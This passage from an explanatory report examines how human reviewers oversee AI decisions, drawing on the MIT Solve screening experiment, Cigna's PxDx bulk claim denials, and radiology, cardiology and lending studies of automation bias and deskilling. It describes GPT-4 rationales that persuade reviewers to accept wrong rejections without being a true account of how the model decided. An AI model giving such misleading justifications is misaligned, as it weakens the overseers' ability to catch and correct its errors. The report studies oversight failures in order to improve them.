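A submission had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve regards three as objective, including whether the idea has reached the prototype stage. The two subjective criteria are whether the application is complete and intelligible and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside judge's time. Screeners always had the full application and a timer set to two and a half minutes for each one.

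Each screener worked under two of three conditions. In the first, screeners saw no AI recommendation. In the second, they saw whether the language model GPT-4 would pass or fail the submission on each criterion. In the third, they also saw a short written rationale for each verdict. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's, including those in the "no AI" column, where screeners couldn't see its verdict.

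| Submissions | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI would reject | 38% | About 60% | About 65% |
| AI would reject on objective grounds | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| AI would reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Seeing the AI's recommendation had a large effect on screeners, mostly making them harsher. They passed 68% of submissions when they worked alone, 62% when they saw a bare recommendation and 57% when it came with a rationale, while the AI would have passed 42%. Adding the rationale had a clear further effect only on subjective rejections. Experts shifted about as much as everyone else, but they counted as experts because of their ties to MIT Solve and didn't necessarily know about healthcare.

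These figures don't isolate anchoring, because a sensible person also changes their mind after hearing a good second opinion. To separate the two, a researcher would have to keep the information the same and vary the order. In interviews afterwards, several screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the recommendation. If they agreed with fewer wrong outputs that way, anchoring would be the likely explanation. Judging first takes longer, though, and wouldn't stop a recruiter from counting the gap in the CV twice.

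Lane and colleagues measured decision quality using outside experts' ratings of the submissions, but their reported results differ between versions of the paper. In the early version, screeners given bare recommendations chose better submissions than those given written rationales or no AI help. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both AI groups did better than the unaided screeners. The newest version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only from bare recommendations. In all three versions, written rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not lead to better decisions than bare recommendations did.

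The harm fell on good ideas that the AI had wrongly rejected. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners overrode those rejections 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time when they also saw a rationale. This is the most worrying result in the study, but it is rather fragile because the AI rejected only 28 submissions in all, and only some of those were good.

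### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if explanations of wrong outputs tend to differ from explanations of right ones. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any verdict. If its argument for a wrong rejection reads as well as its argument for a correct one, the reviewer can't use the argument to tell them apart. But people find coherent prose convincing, and in the conference version of the experiment, persuasive rationales that were consistent across the criteria increased agreement with the AI.

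Readers may also take the rationale for a record of how the system reached its verdict, which Lane and colleagues say it is not. GPT-4 generates the text of the verdict and the rationale in the same process, and the researchers describe the result as a plausible narrative written without special access to the model's workings.

This would explain why the rationales mattered more for subjective criteria. If the AI rejects an application for lacking a prototype, a screener can look for one in the application. Screeners who had a rationale and clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule the AI's rejections on objective criteria. But there is nothing to look up when the stated reason is that the idea isn't good enough, and a tired screener may well accept the AI's argument instead of judging the idea themselves.

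A later experiment had similar results in a different setting. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to make 20 predictions each, about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

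The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but neutral ones made people follow the AI more often. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Extreme persuasion was less effective, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The participants were not professionals and had little at stake, so the study is better evidence of the general tendency than of its size in a hospital or a bank.

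Marusich and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study by Leichtmann and others in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms, and earlier work of their own in which people decided better when they could see how uncertain a prediction was. A good uncertainty estimate can help because it is higher on average for wrong predictions, whereas the fluency of a text doesn't indicate whether it is true.

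*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) infers from the MIT Solve results that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold rationales altogether. That is hard to reconcile with laws that call for a reviewer to understand and interpret the output. A screening tool could instead point to facts in the file that the reviewer can check, without arguing for a decision.

### Errors too rare to look for

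New reviewers expect mistakes and look for them. After several hundred correct outputs, they expect the next one to be correct too. They spend less time on each output and need a stronger sign of trouble before they stop one. When a wrong output comes, they give it the same brief look as the others.

The clearest evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Errors are similarly rare for a reviewer of a good AI system, though reading a loan file is not the same as scanning a bag.

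Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as a system takes over more of the thinking, its reviewers have less first-hand command of the work and become less able to tell when the system is wrong. A break or a warning may restore attention, but lost skill takes much longer to recover, and a junior employee who has only ever checked the machine's answers may never have developed it.

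When errors are rare, reviewers also have less financial incentive to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find, in research reported by Knowledge at Wharton, that as AI becomes more reliable, companies may have to pay more to motivate people to oversee it. As a rough illustration, suppose that a proper check takes effort the reviewer values at £1, and that the employer pays a bonus for each error found. If one output in 100 is wrong, the bonus must exceed £100 to make checking worthwhile, and if one in 10,000 is wrong, it must exceed £10,000. Few employers will pay that much, and those who pay a flat wage have to rely on the reviewer's conscience.

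### Queues, screens and the cost of disagreeing

The hiring manager with one minute per application saved time for the most likely hires. Other reviewers in a hurry save it for cases that look doubtful, which the system often marks, for instance by scoring them amber. The system's confident errors then get the least attention. The MIT Solve experiment can't show how much this matters, because every condition had the same timer.

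Even a patient reviewer can miss a bad output when the screen shows only a colour or a summary, and adding the evidence behind a button may not help much. Rand (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could see why an AI system had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They often chose not to look, and were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment.

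Incentives also affect whether reviewers act on a mistake they have noticed. A reviewer has to answer for a wrong override, but most of the benefit of a correct one goes to the applicant or patient, so a reviewer who cares about their job approves borderline cases.

Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Debby Day, a former medical director at the insurer, kept finding mistakes in files prepared by the company's nurses, including the wrong name, the wrong body part and the wrong disease. In one file, a nurse had entered the mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected it and prevented an almost certain denial. By her account, her managers put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster. This is one doctor's story, and the mistakes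 came from nurses rather than software, but someone reviewing software outputs under the same pressure to work faster would have the same reason to stop looking for errors.

### The bulk denials at Cigna

Day had a file to read, but other Cigna doctors denied claims without one, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of its medical directors signed the denial letter, and internal records show that the same doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

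The system behind the letter was called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, and was much simpler than modern AI. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a medical director signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records, and one doctor recalled that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

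Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

The missing file and the speed of the work are enough to explain why these doctors approved everything. Automation bias played little part, because it means following the machine despite other evidence, and the doctors had no other evidence in front of them.

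Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found it had been justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna itself estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

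Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so patients still receive care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, found the explanation unconvincing because the company had been paying these claims before it introduced the system.

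Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse the company of breaking a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that on 30 March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead but held that none of the plaintiffs had properly made out a claim for denied benefits. He allowed them to try again. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three of them had no standing to challenge PxDx.

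On 24 August 2026, the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking the court for slightly later deadlines. Two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would ask on 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, and written arguments would continue until March 2027. An existing order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. The main question, whether signing denials in batches counts as the review the law requires, was still undecided when the stipulation was filed.

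### Who takes the blame

Van Terheyden suspected from his letter that the doctor who signed it had taken little care. He was right, but other people had designed the process so that a doctor could sign without taking any.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the signatory's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Automation takes over most of the control, but the organisation leaves a person at the end with formal responsibility. When something goes wrong, investigators find that person's action first, and a design choice that a committee made years earlier is much harder to see.

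One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed, so they reduced the supply of emergency water. The operators received much of the blame for the accident.

An approval log makes it easy to blame the reviewer. It shows who approved the case and when, but probably not the hourly target or the document that was missing from the screen. The reviewer can explain that they never saw the document, but having approved the case without it may sound even worse.

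The blame doesn't always stay with the reviewer. The California plaintiffs are suing Cigna, not the doctors who signed the denials. But some reviewers in a weak position are less innocent than Elish's operators, and it seems fair to expect a licensed doctor to object to signing tens of thousands of denials without reading them.

Organisations can gain from a nominal review even if nobody sets out to find a scapegoat. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost. Because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it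 on medical grounds, Cigna could save money only if a doctor signed the denial without spending time reviewing it.

Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar temptation to add an employee as a formality. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate. Review can become a formality even when the organisation acts in good faith. Many employers in the ICO's recruitment study believed their managers were making the decisions, and had little reason to check as long as the process was quick and no one complained.

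### When agreement is the right answer

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the system may be right. If a system is correct 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 99% of cases. Over 50 cases, the system has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes, so a perfect reviewer would probably approve everything. Unbroken agreement becomes suspicious only over a much longer run, because the chance of 500 correct outputs in a row is under 1%.

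Disagreement can also do harm. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms that used a test to screen job applicants. Where managers seemed to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people they hired did worse on average. As the review notes, this doesn't establish that managers should always have less discretion, but it suggests that overrides aren't proof of good judgement. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, only 24 of the 80 people who saw a bare prediction were more accurate than the AI, so the other 56 would have been at least as accurate if they had copied it.

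The MIT Solve experiment partly supports this view. When screeners saw the AI's recommendations without rationales, their agreement with it rose from 54% to 73% and their decisions improved. Adding rationales raised agreement only to 75%, but according to Ayoubi, screeners became half as likely to rescue a good idea that the AI had rejected. The overall agreement rate therefore can't identify rubber-stamping, and an organisation has to check whether agreement falls when the system is wrong.

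The same reasoning gives Cigna a partial defence. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed PxDx, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny. If the list was nearly always correct, most of the 300,000 denials were correct too. ProPublica's reporting includes no error rate, and we can't infer one from the low number of appeals, because many people pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than argue. But even if the list was perfect, the doctors weren't reviewing the claims, because they had no patient file and would have signed just as quickly if the list had been wrong.

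## What is an expert in the loop, and do experts catch more errors?

Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors, so the company had experts in its loop, but they still signed denials in batches. Expertise doesn't help reviewers who never open the file. A fairer test would compare how many wrong outputs trained and untrained reviewers stop when both look at the evidence. Researchers have run few such tests, and the question is harder to answer because people use "expert in the loop" for several different jobs.

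### Where the phrase comes from

It is unclear who coined "expert in the loop". Writers in several professions seem to have taken "human in the loop" and replaced "human" with the kind of person they trusted. Medicine uses "clinician in the loop", which BMJ Future Health (2026) describes as an idea borrowed from engineering. American, European and World Health Organization bodies all recommend some form of it, in which clinicians review and approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. TDWI's "qualified expert in the loop" applies the same idea to loans and triage.

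Market researchers prefer "professional in the loop". In Research World's *The Problem with “Human in the Loop”*, Ray Poynter, who chairs the professional standards committee of the research association Esomar, describes how the phrase arose. At a breakfast event, someone repeated that AI needs a human in the loop, and Debrah Harding, who runs another research body, the MRS, asked, "Will my mum do?" Later, on LinkedIn, Johanna Thompson summed up the discussion with the new phrase.

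In all these versions the expert is a qualified person who reviews outputs, the sense closest to meaningful human review. But specialists also help to build AI systems, for example by outlining tumours on thousands of scans so that a model can learn to find them. Their work may improve every later output, but their involvement usually ends before the model is used on real patients. A supplier who advertises "experts in the loop" could mean either arrangement, so a hospital should ask which.

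Poynter wants a third arrangement called "expert-driven loops", which he credits to the AI podcaster Jordan Wilson. The expert designs the workflow, supplies the context, knows the standards the output has to meet and can tell when the AI is wrong. Poynter's main reason is the volume of work. If AI produces ten times as much next year, people can't do ten times as much careful checking, so the expert has to influence the process earlier.

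*Human-in-the-loop isn't enough anymore*, by the advisory firm Wipfli, describes some of the practical steps. An organisation first writes down how its experts decide, including which factors matter, what exceptions exist and what would change the outcome. The AI then works within those rules. When experts review an output, they check whether the model reasoned as they would have, rather than whether the result looks right.

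Good rules can prevent many errors at once, and a written standard gives reviewers something to compare the output with. But an expert who writes the rules in advance can't stop a wrong rejection later, so someone still has to review individual decisions. Wipfli's question for reviewers also has a weakness, because a language model's written rationale is a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

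The most ambitious version of the proposal replaces the single expert with a team of specialists, because few people know the subject, the software and the law equally well.

Several of these advocates have a commercial interest in expert review. Wipfli's article ends by inviting associations to hire the firm, and Poynter runs training for the researchers who would become the professionals in the loop. This doesn't make them wrong, and Poynter's complaint that "human in the loop" has turned into "liability in the loop" fits the Cigna case well. But neither article includes measurements of how experts perform compared with other people.

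### Expert in what?

A reviewer can be an expert in the subject, the system or the rules, and expertise in one doesn't make someone an expert in the others. A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like, an engineer may know that the software does badly on scans from older machines, and a lawyer knows what the hospital must tell the patient.

Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that the purpose of the review should decide what the reviewer needs to know. The reviewer has to understand the subject if the organisation wants accuracy, how the AI works if it wants transparency, and the law if it wants legal compliance. If it wants fairness, the organisation must first define fairness and how to measure it. Dinstein and Kim work for the insurance and advisory group Marsh McLennan and its Marsh business, but write in a personal capacity.

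Dinstein and Kim give the example of a customer service chatbot. It mostly needs to be accurate, so they would choose experienced customer service staff to review it and give them the authority to step in on matters such as refunds. A chatbot that only helps people find forms needs no such reviewer, because a customer who lands on the wrong page can easily go to another. They add that a human can make some automated tasks worse, such as reducing noise in photographs.

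Their other example is a tool that screens CVs, where the aims are fairness and transparency. They would choose someone with recruiting experience. This seems to contradict their argument, because they argue that transparency calls for knowledge of the system and fairness for a defined measure, and a recruiter may have neither. The recruiter may also not know the rules, and so not realise that ignoring the red candidates makes those rejections solely automated decisions.

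Knowing the subject can be of little help when a fault shows up only across many cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a model that warned staff in hundreds of American hospitals about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals began using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The clinicians using it knew sepsis well, but each saw alerts for one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how the model performed overall.

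Another system in Sánchez's review chose patients for extra care by predicting what their care would cost. Because American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it passed over many Black patients who needed help. When researchers simulated choosing patients by a direct measure of illness instead, the proportion of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could have agreed with every cost prediction without noticing that cost was the wrong measure to use.

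### Radiologists who saw wrong answers

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on subject expertise, because researchers can compare a radiologist's reading with a known answer. Experts missed computer errors even before modern AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and others in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and others on electrocardiograms, in which correct advice made physicians more accurate and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

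Those studies showed that specialists can be misled, but an employer also needs to know whether more experience helps. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each reader assigned mammograms to a category in BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The readers also saw a suggested category for each image, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

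The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
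| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did more than twice as well as the beginners, though they still got more than half of those cases wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would conclude that it could save money by giving the job to its most junior radiologists.

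The less experienced readers were also misled more when the AI suggested too high a category. The researchers' measure of bias in those cases was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to real clinics. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than the systems that hospitals use. These differences could distort the result in either direction. Frequent mistakes should make radiologists suspicious of the AI, so they might catch even fewer errors in a clinic, where errors are rarer. But they also have more reason to concentrate when the patient is real. The very experienced group had only five members, so its figure could easily change in a larger study.

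*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a real commercial system and found a larger advantage for experts. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

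Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans. Without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that the harmless features were not aneurysms, but with it they were certain in only 7. With the AI, they also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these features, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with the AI and without it.

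Yet the trainees also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, while the most experienced readers found 94% alone and 97% with it. So as reviewers, the senior radiologists helped mainly by dismissing false alarms, which would have spared patients further scans. But each group had only three readers, so one specialist who was unusually reluctant to accept the AI's findings could account for much of the difference.

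Two readers told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they personally doubted that there was an aneurysm. More training in brain anatomy wouldn't help, because their concern was legal.

Experts seem to have more trouble when the AI misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm, which at least directs the radiologist to a spot on the image to judge. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and deliberately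 included many AI errors, but it suggests that specialists may not look in the right place when the AI misses a cancer, even one they could easily recognise.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing system

The systems in these studies made occasional mistakes, but a system can also get steadily worse. A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 tested whether physicians would notice this decline. Mark Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, reports the results in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026).

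The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so.

In the last stage every AI answer was wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with the AI. Their 58% accuracy therefore implies a detection rate (the share of wrong outputs they caught) of about 58%. How good that is depends on how many answers they could choose from. If there were only two, random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

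Many physicians must have corrected several of the system's answers without concluding that the system was broken. A physician who hears a murmur the AI missed can blame a difficult recording and move on to the next patient. To see that the AI is failing, they would have to remember their disagreements and notice that these were becoming more common, and their training covers tracking a machine's error rate much less thoroughly than it covers the heart. The researchers suggest leaving that job to the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

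The trial also tested having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer, which the MIT Solve screeners had asked for. This didn't improve the physicians' performance. In the last stage, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely doesn't say whether the gap was statistically significant. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that stage, so the physicians may not have had good enough evidence for judging first to help.

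The results also call for caution because the trial took place in a laboratory and tested one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so suddenly. The researchers call their findings initial evidence. Neely expects that a credit officer or junior lawyer who approves an agent's output 50 times a day would do no better than these physicians. He may be right, but the trial included nobody from outside medicine, and a wrong figure in a loan file may be easier to spot than a faint heart murmur.

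### Does it help to learn about AI?

If subject experts miss failures because they don't understand the software, training might help. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received the normal suggestions.

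As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped, or how much. A general course may explain that language models sometimes invent facts, but a reviewer of one particular tool most needs to know which kinds of case that tool gets wrong.

Part of the problem may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors may therefore need practice in questioning advice from any source, including senior colleagues.

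### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The largest experiment outside medicine comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would stop an AI system from discriminating.

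The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they could measure. As a stand-in for a job, they asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The same people also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple in value and chose how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" kind did not use either attribute.

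Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some worked alone, some saw the fair AI's grades and some saw the generic AI's. The researchers had warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and had shown them how much weight it gave to each characteristic. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

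The professionals were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Without any AI, they tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women instead.

The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades put one applicant two points ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by copying the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

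This is consistent with the result for women, because a recruiter can ignore the AI in most cases and still lean towards it slightly in the rest. Nobody would notice the difference in 12 choices, but a company that made thousands would hire noticeably fewer women. The recruiters' own preferences also affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so the recruiters added their own bias to whatever the AI contributed. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

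The experiment may be unfair to professionals, since recruiters don't normally have to predict how quickly a stranger can add numbers. In later interviews and workshops with 13 participants, recruiters and bankers said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, which the experiment had reduced to a single interview score. But a hiring manager who looks at a coloured score and a two-line summary doesn't have much more information than the experiment provided.

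The interviews also give a reason to doubt that recruiting experience is the right qualification for a fairness reviewer. Participants put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions were right.

That complaint reflects a difference between experience and expertise. A radiologist can often find out later whether a suspicious patch was cancer and learn from the answer. Recruiters rarely learn what became of the people they turned down, so after 20 years they may be more confident but no better at spotting a wrong rejection.

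### Can experts lose the skill they are there for?

Deskilling is the loss of ability that may follow when AI takes over part of an expert's work. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) by Budzyń and colleagues. Many clinics now use AI that draws a box on the screen around possible growths.

The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Sánchez reports that the researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a relative drop of about a fifth.

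If the AI caused that drop, a few months of using it were enough to make experienced specialists worse at their job. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so another change in those months, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the drop. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or were paying less attention when no box appeared.

A Norwegian trial gave a more reassuring result in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies in their careers, and experienced ones more than 1,000. The table gives the share of examinations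 in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards they seemed to keep some of the gain, but that lasting gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Some of the doctors who found the fewest growths did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group.

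The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors had to switch between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the time the researchers tested their unaided skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI has gone. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, which would make them unlikely to lose skill by using it. It didn't improve their results, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

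A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after their clinic introduced AI. But the study ran for three years, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish study more closely matches the situation of someone who reviews AI outputs every day, because the AI stays in use, but its design is the weaker of the two. Sánchez proposes that hospitals test how well clinicians perform without AI and treat the results as a possible safety indicator. An employer could test loan officers or recruiters in the same way by giving them some cases without the AI's score. None of these studies shows how much unaided work reviewers need to maintain their skills.

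### What expertise buys, and the missing comparisons

The mammography figures give a rough estimate of how many more AI errors an employer can expect a senior reviewer to correct than a beginner. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A very experienced reader would correct 45.5% of the AI's errors and a beginner 19.8%, so the senior reader would correct about one more error in every 200 cases. The senior reviewer's higher salary is easier to justify when that error is a missed cancer than when it is a misdirected customer enquiry.

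Even that advantage depends on conditions the employer controls. The senior radiologists could see the whole image and had years of practice reading images unaided. An expert who sees only a summary, or must justify every override to a manager, may do no better than a beginner. If the fault lies in how the system performs across thousands of cases, the employer needs someone to study those cases together, however qualified the reviewers are.

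The estimate also compares two kinds of radiologist, whereas most organisations are choosing between experts and non-experts. A bank, for example, wants to know whether a loan officer will catch more of the AI's mistakes than a clerk with a day's training. The Joint Research Centre tested only professionals, and the heart-sound trial included only physicians. The MIT Solve experiment included both experts and students, but its experts didn't necessarily know the subject.

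These experiments also don't separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the system. Researchers could do so by giving the same outputs, some of them wrong, to four groups of reviewers: subject experts who had studied the tool's typical failures, subject experts who hadn't, and two matching groups of non-experts. A fifth group working without the AI would show how hard the cases were on their own. If non-experts who knew the tool's typical failures caught as many errors as subject experts who didn't, that would suggest many organisations are hiring reviewers for the wrong kind of knowledge.

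Poynter and Wipfli may well be right that an expert does more good by designing the process than by checking its results. Testing this would require a separate study of expert-driven workflows, with an expert's design run alongside an ordinary one and a count of the errors that reach customers from each.

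## Does a cross-functional team oversee AI better than one or two employees?

A bank that picks an experienced loan officer to review its lending software gets someone who knows credit. That person may not notice the software deteriorating, and may not know which facts about an applicant the law puts off limits. Supporters of the stronger expert-in-the-loop proposal would add people who do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

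1. AI systems fail in several different ways.
2. No single person recognises all of those failures.
3. One or two monitors are a point of failure, and managers can easily overrule them.
4. Oversight therefore needs a team that combines several kinds of expertise.

### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

Different faults call for different knowledge, as the sepsis model and the system that passed over Black patients showed, but some faults may be more common than others. If nearly all of a tool's mistakes are misread payslips, a lawyer and a data scientist will spend most of their time on cases where they have little to add.

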